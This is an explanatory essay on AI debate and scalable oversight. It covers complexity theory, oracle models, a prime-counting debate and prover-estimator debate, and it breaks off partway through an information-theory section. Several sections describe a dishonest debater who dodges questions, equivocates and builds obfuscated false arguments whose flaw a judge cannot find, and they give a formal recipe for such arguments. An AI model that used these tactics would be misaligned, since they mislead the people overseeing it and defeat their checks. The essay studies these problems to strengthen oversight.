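# Treating a judge's missing knowledge as costly computation or experiment in models of AI oversight

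## The judge, the debate and the oracle

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for the supervisor to check directly. Developers train models partly on human verdicts about their output, and a verdict is of little use if the person giving it cannot follow the proof, program or study being judged. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides which is right.

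Theoretical work on debate mostly models the judge as a computer with limited time, but real judges also lack facts. One argument is that this makes no fundamental difference, because a judge could in principle derive, look up or measure any missing fact, and the only question is how much work that would take. Assessing this argument requires some knowledge of the debate game, a little complexity theory, and the concept of an oracle, which theorists use to give a computation access to answers from an outside source.

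### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the debate game in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question, and their answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. A developer would train the debaters by self-play, in which copies of a model play against each other repeatedly. The program AlphaZero learned Go this way.

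"AI safety via debate" uses a running example about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. Neither has discussed the beaches or the February weather. A full justification of the answer would be a tree of every point and counterpoint, far too large for anyone to read, whereas a single debate follows one branch. When both debaters are strong, that branch is evidence about the whole tree, because a debater with a better argument would have used it.

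All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They hope that, if the claim holds, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

### A judge with little time

To analyze the game mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that takes a statement and returns one bit, true or false, in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. For an input of 100 symbols, the cube is a million steps, while an exponential algorithm that takes $2^{100}$ steps needs about $10^{30}$. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough definition of "feasible", so H can do a reasonable amount of work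 but cannot search through every possibility. The debaters have unlimited computing power. This makes it possible to study how much a weak supervisor can get out of strong systems when their computing power is not a constraint.

The model idealises the judge in two ways. Irving and colleagues point out the first, which is that their judge is limited but never makes a mistake. The second is that the correct answer depends entirely on the question as written, so H has all the relevant information from the start and lacks only the time to work out what follows from it.

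Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which are the ones H can answer unaided. NP contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if someone supplies 300 names, a computer can easily check them by looking up 44,850 pairs.

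PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. This limit is looser than it looks because an algorithm can erase its memory and reuse it. Time can't be reused in this way, as Ryan Williams of MIT points out in Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025).

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Theorists believe that each class is strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, which settles an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question. But Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result provides no technique for separating the traditional classes. The gap matters for debate because, if P and PSPACE were the same class,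 H could in principle answer alone every question that a debate helps it to answer.

### From P to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues climb from P to PSPACE by adding statements to the debate. With no statements at all, the judge simply computes $H(q)$ for a question $q$, and the reach is P. With one statement, Alice offers a solution $x$ and the judge checks it. The answer is "yes" exactly when some $x$ exists for which $H(q,x)=1$, and the reach is NP. Now let Bob reply with an objection $y$. The answer is "yes" when

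$$\exists x\, \forall y.\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

that is, when Alice has a statement that survives every objection Bob could make. Each further turn adds another "there is" for Alice or another "for every" for Bob.

If the number of turns in a debate may grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play solves the problem. The proof is very short, because a textbook result already puts every PSPACE problem into this alternating form. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, trace the idea to 1981 work by Chandra and others on alternating Turing machines. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit, and the simulation of a physical process over exponentially many steps, as long as a description of the process at any one moment stays small.

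Counting prime numbers illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to a number $x$ with $n$ binary digits. A computer can test any single number for primality in polynomial time, but there are about $2^n$ numbers to test. Hirsch, Kessler and Mendlovic (2022), in *Computing $\pi(N)$*, give a faster elementary method that counts the primes in roughly $\sqrt{x}$ steps. *A Note on Algorithms for Computing $p_n$* (2025) reports that both of the leading approaches take about that many steps at their best. For a number of 200 binary digits, this is still some $10^{30}$ steps, far more than the judge can carry out.

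In the debate, Alice states the number of primes up to $x$ and the number up to $x/2$. The difference is her count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits it in the same way, and Bob again picks the part where he says she is lying. They continue until a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Here is a full debate for $x = 16$, where the true count is 6 and Alice claims 7.

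| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 up to 8, 3 above |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 up to 12, 2 above |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 up to 14, 1 above |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | the judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5 |

The judge has checked four small sums and tested one number. For an $x$ of 200 binary digits, the debate needs about 200 halvings, far fewer than $10^{30}$ steps. If Alice tells the truth at the start, she can keep telling it at every split, and Bob has no winning reply.

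The honest player in this game needs enormous powers, since Bob must know the true count in every range that comes up. For this reason, Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect trainable systems to cover all of PSPACE. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduces the debaters' workload to a feasible level for a narrower range of problems. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that a judge needs to consult only on the order of $\log n$ places in the record of a debate.

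By the end of the prime debate, the judge has learned something without receiving any outside information. The number of primes up to $x$ follows from the definition of a prime, so a judge with enough time could have worked it out alone.

### Oracles, queries and transcripts

Most questions that people want to ask an AI depend on outside answers, which theorists model with an oracle machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. An oracle machine, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it, is a Turing machine that can also write a string $z$, called a query, on its tape and receive an answer $O(z)$, either 0 or 1, in a single step. The oracle $O$ is a black box, so no party can see where the answer comes from. In a noisy version, each answer is an independent random draw, so the same query may get different answers.

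A transcript is the written record of every step of a computation, including the oracle answers it used. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) gives the example of a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The reviewer searches the literature, keeps the randomised trials that ran for at least six weeks and have no clear flaws of method, and then combines the results statistically. The statistics are ordinary computation, but deciding whether a trial has a clear flaw requires a query to human judgement, which is the oracle here. The transcript would contain one such answer for each trial. Anyone can check an ordinary step by applying the rules again, but the only way to check an oracle answer is to ask the oracle.

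In most debate theory the black box stands for human judgement, and Li and colleagues still model it that way. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues define theirs more broadly, to include search results, camera or sensor observations, and the output of other software. An oracle whose answers come from measurement, observation or experiment is a world oracle, and a query to it is one measurement or one experiment. The notation is the same whatever is in the box, and every query formally counts as one step, whether it involves reading a thermometer or running a ten-year trial.

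Both the debaters and the judge may query the oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that when a debater makes a query during training, the model predicts a human's answer from what it has already learned, whereas a human rater actually answers the judge's queries. Only the judge's queries count as human effort. With a world oracle, the debaters would likewise predict the result of an experiment, and the judge would have somebody run it.

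In the theorems, the debaters are called provers and the judge a verifier. A debate certifies the answer if it meets two conditions. When the true answer is "yes", the honest debater must get the judge to say "yes" with at least a stated probability above one half. When the true answer is "no", the probability that the judge says "yes" must stay under a stated figure below one half. Both conditions must hold against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can make the probability of error as small as desired.

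### Short of time and short of facts

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) lists "limited cognitive capacity" and "lack of domain knowledge" as separate items among the reasons a human judge can fail. Chess is one of its examples of limited capacity. The whole position is on the board and the rules are common knowledge, so a judge who cannot find the best move lacks only reasoning. The holiday debate illustrates missing information, because a judge who has never dealt with the passport office cannot work out by reasoning alone that a passport takes two weeks.

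The literature often doesn't separate a judge's lack of knowledge from a lack of reasoning power. Irving and Askell say alignment should aim for the answer a person would give with all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think, which removes both limits at once. When Irving and colleagues planned experiments in 2018, they had no AI systems that reasoned better than people in general, so they proposed giving the debaters information that the judge could not see. Debaters who knew more than the judge would stand in for debaters who reasoned better. This substitution is convenient, but it assumes that a judge who lacks facts is a fair model of a judge who lacks reasoning power. In the same paper, they warn that a debater can usefully show the judge a small piece of something too large to read, such as part of a webpage, only if the piece cannot be a lie. They add that no useful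 debate is possible about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

The three proposed remedies for missing information are derivation, search and experiment. Derivation means working the fact out from what the judge already has. If the judge has the passport office's rules and they set a deadline, for example, the judge can calculate the latest date of delivery. Search means finding the fact where someone has already recorded it, such as the office's page of current waiting times. Experiment means acting and observing the result, in this case by sending off an application and seeing when the passport comes. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving give a formal version of derivation. They allow the oracle for human judgement to answer "I don't know", and then assume that a program can break any query the AI can answer into a longer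 series of steps that a human can judge.

If derivation, search and experiment differ only in the resources they require, a theory of judges who lack time also covers judges who lack facts, and a query to the passport office can be treated as a slow subroutine. If they differ in some other way, a judge can learn some facts only from the world. Which facts are these, and what can a debate between two AIs certify about them once the judge can query the world?

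## The argument that missing knowledge is only costly work

An AI can know more than its judge in two ways. It may have reached an answer by reasoning that the judge cannot follow, or it may have learned things from data that the judge has never seen. Anyone who thinks that a judge's ignorance is only a matter of expense has to deal with both. No single author does so at length, but work on debate and on the budget for oversight supplies most of an argument:

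1. Human judgement is a computation, and so is whatever goes on inside an AI. Each can therefore simulate the other, with at most a polynomial slowdown.
2. So if an AI can reach an answer by reasoning, a human can reach it too, through steps that a human can check. The human route is just longer.
3. Whatever the AI learned from data, the judge could learn by collecting the same data or running the same experiments.
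4. What limits a judge in practice is therefore the budget, and methods such as debate exist to stretch it.

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving defend the simulation claim against the objection that some of an AI's computations may not break down into steps that a human can judge. They rely on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If brains and AI systems both compute, the human route to an answer is longer than the AI's by at most a polynomial factor. Brown-Cohen and Irving concede that a polynomial factor can still be far too large.

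The claim about budgets comes from Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. Shlegeris thinks researchers too often picture an AI whose actions no human could ever understand. In the more central case, a human would eventually understand any one of the AI's actions after a long investigation, but the AI takes so many actions that no budget would cover investigating them all this way.

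### What simulation gives the judge

The Church–Turing thesis supports less of this argument than it seems to. Copeland and Shagrir, in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, point out that many different claims now go by that name, and the original one, from 1936, was about human computation. The extended thesis covers machines of every kind and adds a claim about speed. Quantum computers are the usual reason to doubt it, since they appear to factor numbers exponentially faster than ordinary machines can. Today's AI systems run on ordinary chips, though, so a person with enough time and paper could in principle run a language model by hand.

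But the clerk would learn only what the model outputs. Suppose the model's answer is that a passport takes three weeks. The clerk can check every multiplication and confirm that the model outputs this answer, but none of those steps is about passports or gives a reason to believe the answer. To help a judge, the steps have to be about the question, and the thesis doesn't guarantee that such steps exist.

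Brown-Cohen and Irving make the further assumption explicit in a model with two oracles. The judge's oracle, $O_J$, is the one for human judgement, which may answer "I don't know". The debaters' oracle, $O_D$, returns what the AI would answer to a query $z$, with the same option. The AI knows everything the human knows, so whenever $O_J(z)$ is a definite answer, $O_D(z)$ is the same answer. On other queries the AI has an answer and the human doesn't. A cost function $c$ connects the two oracles. Brown-Cohen and Irving suppose that there is a program $P$, with access only to the judge's oracle, such that

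$$P^{O_J}(z)=O_D(z)\quad\text{within } c(|z|)\text{ steps},$$

where $|z|$ is the length of the query. In other words, everything the AI knows has a finite price in steps that the judge can check.

This equation assumes that missing knowledge is only costly work. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that for some pairs of oracles, the debaters' oracle is so much stronger that there is no hope of doing anything interesting with access to the judge's oracle alone. The cost function excludes those pairs by stipulation. The Church–Turing thesis can't exclude them, because it concerns computations, and an oracle's contents need not come from a computation. If $O_D$ held the result of an experiment that nobody had reported to the judge, there might be no such program $P$, no matter how much work was allowed. Information theory can be used to state this possibility exactly.

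### What a polynomial slowdown costs

Suppose every query can be answered with enough work. An AI solves a problem in 10,000 steps, and each step expands into 10,000 steps that a human can check, for a total of 100 million. A complexity theorist would call this a mild slowdown, since the length has only been squared. But a person checking one step a minute, day and night, would need 190 years.

Debate spares the judge nearly all of this work. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. But Alice still has to write all 100 million steps, whereas the AI was useful because it needed only 10,000. Brown-Cohen and Irving consider a case in which the human version is about as long as the entire dataset the AI trained on. Training has compressed the dataset into quick heuristics, and a full argument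 that a human could check would have to undo that compression.

Recursion can reduce the number of steps Alice has to write, but only if Bob knows which step to pick. Alice writes out her own 10,000 steps, Bob picks the one he disputes, and Alice expands only that one into its 10,000 human-checkable steps. Bob picks one of these, and the judge checks it with at most one query. Alice has written 20,000 steps instead of 100 million. With three levels of the same size, she would write 30,000 steps instead of a trillion.

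Alignment researchers have also argued online about how literally to take the polynomial-time judge. One participant reasoned that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, but that debate at its theoretical optimum does solve such problems, so safety arguments about the optimum do not apply to real machines. Another replied that P is only an analogy for what people can do. If humans could solve everything in P and machines could solve nothing outside it, no machine could do anything that a human can't. This second participant could solve any logic puzzle of a certain kind with fewer than ten clauses, although the general problem is among the hardest in NP, but could not multiply a trillion numbers together, although that is in P. Complexity classes describe how the work grows as inputs get longer, whereas a person has a fixed number of hours. Both participants were willing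 to accept that AI offers at most a polynomial speedup over humans, so accepting that limit does not resolve their disagreement.

Another comment in the same discussion gives the example of the task "ignore the input and print a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem", which is in P because a program can have the proof written into it. A task is in P if a fast program for it exists, even if nobody has that program. The same holds for facts about the world. Whether a certain drug lowers blood pressure is a yes-or-no question, so either a one-line program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer at once. The judge does not know which of the two to run, and counting a program's steps does not measure that missing knowledge.

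Shlegeris frames the problem in terms of money and hours rather than complexity classes. For example, a project with \$10 million to check a million actions has \$10 for each. If an action takes \$5,000 of an expert's time to understand, it is well within human reach, but the project could investigate only 2,000 of the million. Shlegeris suggests that developers of very powerful models might do best to buy far fewer verdicts and spend much more on each, if those models can learn from fewer examples.

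Shlegeris concedes that some actions are so subtle that checking one would cost more than the whole project. For these, being unable to afford oversight is the same as being unable to carry it out. He does not expect the early models that could transform society to take dangerous actions this subtle, because he does not expect those models to be much smarter than people.

Shlegeris also distinguishes between methods that produce too few verdicts for the money and methods that produce them too late. The distinction matters more for experiments than for reasoning. A judge can speed up most reasoning by hiring more people or buying more computers, but can't get the results of a ten-year trial in its second year by spending more.

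The main example in the discussion under Shlegeris's post is a reviewer who checks a change to a code base. Everything the reviewer needs is in the code, the tests and the record of what the AI did. The example therefore supports the budget view for derivable facts, but it is no evidence about facts that nobody has recorded. In one reply, an author of the work on doubly-efficient debate agrees with the quantitative picture and offers that work as its purest case, but adds that obfuscated arguments bring back non-quantitative aspects.

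### Flaws that nobody can find

An obfuscated argument is a long false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate. Researchers already knew that such arguments were possible in theory, but the arguments became a central worry after a team at OpenAI ran debates between people in 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. Two debaters who knew physics argued about a problem from the book *Thinking Physics*, one for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, before a judge who knew much less physics. One problem is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to read the debate and pick the right answer within ten minutes, more than 90% of the time.

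Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of the argument. In one debate about icebergs, the debater used "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it, depending on which was convenient. To stop this, the team changed the rules so that each round narrowed the dispute to a single claim, and a debater could question an earlier copy of the opponent who did not know how the debate had gone since. Since people can't be copied, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could take the copy's place.

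Even after these changes, Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020), a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. The debaters are asked whether it has any prime factors besides itself. A fast test shows that it does, so the honest debater says yes and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no, splits the range of possible factors at some number $X$, and claims that there is no factor on either side.

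At least one of these two claims is false, but the honest debater cannot say which. Anyone who could reliably tell at every split could factor the number, and no known method factors numbers this large in a feasible time. The smaller factor lies among roughly $2^{1024}$ numbers, so guessing at every split would find it with a probability of about 1 in $10^{308}$. The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that it contains an error nobody can locate. If the judge checks a few steps of each argument, every step checked will almost certainly be correct.

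Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They worry more about the physics arguments, which had no similar feature that would warn a judge. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied.

They also give a general recipe in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false statement $F$. The debater chooses a statement $A$ with an even chance of being true, and claims both $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$. Because $F$ is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and which one it is depends on $A$. The debater then defends each claim in turn. To support a claim $X$, the debater chooses a new even-chance statement $B$ and asserts

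$$B \Rightarrow X \qquad\text{and}\qquad (B \Rightarrow X)\Rightarrow X.$$

If $X$ is true, both assertions are true. If $X$ is false, exactly one is false: the left one if $B$ is true, and the right one if $B$ is false. After $d$ rounds of splitting, a false $X$ yields $2^d$ claims, exactly one of which is false. Each claim is the false one with probability $2^{-d}$, which is about one in a million after 20 rounds.

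Random checks are unlikely to find a single flaw in a long argument. If an argument has $N$ steps and one of them is wrong, checking $k$ different steps at random finds the error with probability $k/N$. For the argument of 100 million steps, a thousand checks give one chance in 100,000 of finding it, and an even chance requires 50 million checks. Random checks work well only when a false argument must contain many errors. If 1% of the steps were wrong, 300 checks would find at least one error about 95% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search at random, or robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws.

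Honest arguments may not meet this standard either. The team drew honest arguments for two physics answers as trees of claims, and each tree had about 30 claims when less than half of it was drawn. At the ends of the branches, the two sides never disagreed by more than roughly 100% versus 96% confidence. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side there, which Barnes and Christiano say is probably unreasonable. They now think that when debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. This class contains problems whose answers have a written proof that a fast randomised checker can verify, and theorists believe it is much smaller than PSPACE.

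The experimental evidence for these conclusions is limited. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said that the team had not robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had written several such arguments, looked them over, and judged that someone with practice could get good at producing them.

Still, even the possibility weakens the argument that missing knowledge is only costly work, as the two-oracle model shows. Alice writes out her 10,000 steps, including some queries that even the debaters' oracle would answer with "I don't know". She fills in definite answers to these, and all but one are right. Bob knows that her conclusion is false but not which answer to attack, so he has to expand every step, and the debate is back to 100 million. The work needed to get an answer therefore depends on both the length of the reasoning and whether somebody can find the mistake.

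### Two replies to obfuscation

Brown-Cohen and Irving first tried to catch Alice bluffing. In the factoring example, Bob can multiply two primes of his choice and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a given interval. If the copy claims to know that there is no such factor, Bob can produce one. They call this a trapdoor instance, a question that looks like the ones in dispute but whose answer Bob secretly knows.

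The method requires Bob to make such questions without Alice being able to recognise them. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that this is sometimes infeasible. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled output that nobody knows how to reverse. If the problem is to find an input that gives a fixed output, Bob can't plant a solution without solving the problem. But if the output may vary, he can choose an input, compute its output, and set that as the target.

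A reader of their post raised a more basic objection, that the fresh copy of Alice could just reply "I don't know". The answer was that her ignorance would count against her only if the planted questions were provably about as hard as the real ones, and that nobody knew how to formalise this usefully. Planting questions about the world is harder still, because Bob can't make up a drug and know in advance what it does. He could use only experiments whose results he has and Alice has not seen.

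In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe a debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into $q$ subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim to continue with and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim. Alice earns points in proportion to the size of Bob's error, and loses them if she gets its direction wrong.

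Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 90%. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only a tenth. If she does the same within that subclaim, he is off by about a hundredth. Alice earns very little, and to earn more she would have to tell the false subclaim from the others, and then the argument would no longer be obfuscated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions, and they bound the computation he needs relative to Alice's own computing power.

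The drawback is that Bob can cast the same doubt on a good argument. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being changed,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\epsilon .$$

A chain of ten steps that must all hold has $\rho = 10$, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion fails. If ten studies all find a drug effective and the conclusion depends on the majority, at least five would have to be wrong to overturn it. A 1% chance of error in each study then leads to at most a 2% chance of failure, so $\rho = 2$. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own example, two thirds of the studies favour the drug, and $\rho = 4$.

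Stability determines how quickly training can catch a liar. With $d$ rounds, developers need on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to get a useful training signal, compared with $q^d$ in an ordinary recursive debate where Bob picks subclaims at random. For the ten unanimous studies, with four equally stable rounds, that is about 16 debates instead of 10,000. However, the bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the result is practical only when each claim splits into a few parts. The first version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem that the July 2026 revision corrects.

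If the only correct argument Alice knows is unstable, the protocol rejects it, because it cannot distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety. They hope that the problems people care about are either exact, as in mathematics, where debaters could supply machine-checked proofs, or noisy, as in empirical science, where arguments tend to be stable. The stability requirement would suit knowledge of the world, which usually rests on many imperfect observations. But stability does not supply those observations, so Alice still has to know the answers to her subclaims, and a judge still has to settle the last one, which in the drug example may mean having somebody repeat a study.

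Opinions differ on how much the new protocol achieves. Barnes, commenting on the post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented *Prover-Estimator Debate*, was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. The first experiments to train language models end to end under the protocol failed. The experimenters blamed a mismatch between the theorems' assumptions and how gradient-based training behaves, and did not think larger scale alone would fix it.

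### Knowledge that comes from data

So far the AI's advantage has been in reasoning. Barnes and Christiano hypothesise that there are broadly two ways of knowing something. One is step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or computation, which debate is designed to check. The other is learning from data and generalising, as when a doctor recognises a rash after seeing hundreds of similar ones.

The physics team met this limit early on, with a question about slinkies, the spring toys, which behave in ways that most people don't expect. Videos show clearly what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. Barnes and colleagues decided to avoid such questions, since they did not expect debate to work when a debater has empirical evidence but no understanding. Yet a judge could have answered the question in a minute by watching a video or playing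 with a slinky. If derivation and experiment are both just work, a judge still needs the right kind, and a debate made only of reasoning offers derivation when the judge here needed an experiment.

Barnes gave Filan a harder case, in which a debater has learned from long practice that thinking about energy works better than thinking about forces for a certain kind of mechanics problem, but has no argument for this beyond past success. In principle, the debater could state how well the rule had worked on each half of the training data, and the opponent could challenge whichever figure was false, much as Bob does when Alice miscounts primes. In practice, neither debater remembers how the rule did on each example, and nobody can go back through all the training data whenever such a claim comes up.

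It is unclear whether deliberate reasoning can replace trained intuition, even in mathematics. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), a forum post, asks this about HCH. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is Christiano's thought experiment in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. Srinivasa Ramanujan wrote down nearly 3,900 mathematical results, many of which seemed to come from nowhere. In one story, a friend gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to $n$, where $n$ is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan answered at once with a continued fraction that gives the solution for every such street.

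Anyone can check that house 204 on a street of 288 houses solves the puzzle, because the numbers from 1 to 203 and from 205 to 288 both add up to 20,706. Finding the continued fraction is much harder. The post accepts that step-by-step reasoning is enough to verify Ramanujan's results, as mathematicians have done for nearly all of them, but expresses doubt that it could reproduce the intuition behind them.

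In a reply to *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, one reader suggests that HCH would have to work out how Ramanujan's intuition works and then copy it, which seems possible but could easily take more than a polynomial budget. That would contradict the claim that the human route is only polynomially longer. In another reply, a reader who had looked into the anecdotes about Ramanujan concluded that he did not think completely differently from other brilliant mathematicians, so anyone able to imitate them could imitate him.

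A debate judge often needs only to be able to verify a claim, and in mathematics there is a proof to verify. But suppose Ramanujan had announced that a certain root cured malaria, as confidently as he announced his theorems. A judge could not settle the matter by citing his excellent record, because that record consists of claims that somebody could check by proof, and it is equally consistent with his being reliable only about mathematics.

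### Learning the prior

Christiano proposed a way to turn knowledge gained from data back into something a judge can inspect, and called it learning the prior. Barnes explains a simplified version, imitative generalisation, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021). The idea is to search for the best possible set of notes for a human reader. Let $D$ be a collection of past questions $x$ with known answers $y$, and let $Z$ be a text that contains instructions and background facts. The search looks for the $Z$ that maximises

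$$\log \text{Prior}(Z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P(y\mid x,Z).$$

The first term measures how plausible people find the notes before they see any data. The second measures how well people would predict the known answers if they took the notes as true. Together they form Bayes' rule in logarithms, with people judging both terms. To save labour, developers train models to imitate these judgements. Once the search has found the best notes, people use them to answer new questions, and an AI learns to imitate those answers.

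Barnes's example is a set of photographs labelled by dog breed, in which every husky happens to stand on snow. The task is to label new photographs, some of which show huskies on grass. An ordinary neural network may learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky". Notes containing that rule would predict the old labels just as well as notes describing a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, so the sum over the data would not separate them, but the human prior does. If people thought the wolf-like description a thousand times more plausible before seeing the old photographs, it would still be a thousand times more plausible afterwards. The scheme therefore picks the notes with that description, and people using them label the huskies on grass correctly.

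This would do for data what the argument from cost promises. The judge would get what the AI had learned from millions of examples in a form that people can read, and nobody would have to go through them all. Christiano saw two large obstacles. Searching for good notes may be much harder than training a network directly on the data, and the predictions would be no better than those of a person who had read the notes, which is worse than those of a person who had practised on the data for years. To address the second obstacle, he proposed letting the notes grow into a library too big for anyone to read and having AIs debate what it implies. The debaters would then need to find errors in all that text, and obfuscated arguments could return.

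Barnes focuses on what form the notes should take. Plain text is hard to search over, and some knowledge may not fit into words at any reasonable length. People can describe a husky, but it is much less clear how to write instructions for predicting how a protein folds. An alternative is a neural network with notes explaining what each part detects. People could then leave parts of the work to the network, as a blind person could label dogs with the help of circuits that detect ears and tails. But it is hard to make sure the notes are true, since a snow detector labelled "husky" would do equally well on the old photographs. Barnes calls the scheme a research proposal, not yet an algorithm, and told Filan that the researchers had no version in mind that seemed likely to work. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later review, calls it an understatement to say that some details still needed working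 out.

Barnes notes that developers can also train a model on questions whose answers nobody yet knows, if someone can find the answers by experiment. She thinks this is unlikely to cover everything a model might have learned from its training data.

Collecting the same data again would supply none of the missing knowledge in the husky case. The old photographs include no husky on grass, so a judge could study all of them for as long as she liked and still have to guess what the label means. The human guess happens to be good here. Where it is bad, the notes will be wrong too, and so will any debate that starts from them, until somebody finds out the breed of a dog standing on grass.

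## Facts that no amount of computation can supply

The husky photographs are one case of a general limit, which information theory states as a theorem. The theorem rests on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If a quantity $W$ takes each value $w$ with probability $p(w)$, its entropy is

$$H(W)=\sum_w p(w)\log_2\frac{1}{p(w)}.$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a two-headed coin has none. The conditional entropy $H(W\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $W$ that remains after learning $X$. The mutual information $I(W;X)=H(W)-H(W\mid X)$ is how much learning $X$ reduces uncertainty about $W$ on average.

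Let $W$ be a fact about the world, $X$ everything the judge has, and $Y$ anything she computes from $X$, with or without random numbers of her own. The data processing inequality is

$$I(W;Y)\le I(W;X).$$

The proof adds up the information in $X$ and $Y$ together, in two different orders:

$$I(W;X)+I(W;Y\mid X)=I(W;Y)+I(W;X\mid Y).$$

The term $I(W;Y\mid X)$ on the left is zero because the judge made $Y$ from $X$ alone, so $Y$ adds no information about $W$ once $X$ is known. The term $I(W;X\mid Y)$ on the right can't be negative because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average. So $I(W;Y)$ is at most $I(W;X)$.

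The hidden coin that Irving and colleagues mention is the extreme case. If nothing the judge has depends on how the coin landed, $I(W;X)=0$, and nothing she computes from $X$ can give her information about it. She will be right half the time however long she thinks. Two debaters who have not seen the coin cannot help her, because their speeches only add more processing. However, the inequality does not limit how much information $X$ contains, and a judge may have far more than she has managed to use.

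### Twenty measurements

Suppose the world is in one of $N$ equally likely states, and nothing the judge has favours any of them. She puts yes-or-no queries to a world oracle and may choose each one in the light of the earlier answers. After $k$ answers there are at most $2^k$ different records of what she heard, and for each record she can name one state. She is therefore right in at most $2^k$ of the $N$ cases:

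$$\Pr[\text{right}]\le \frac{2^k}{N}.$$

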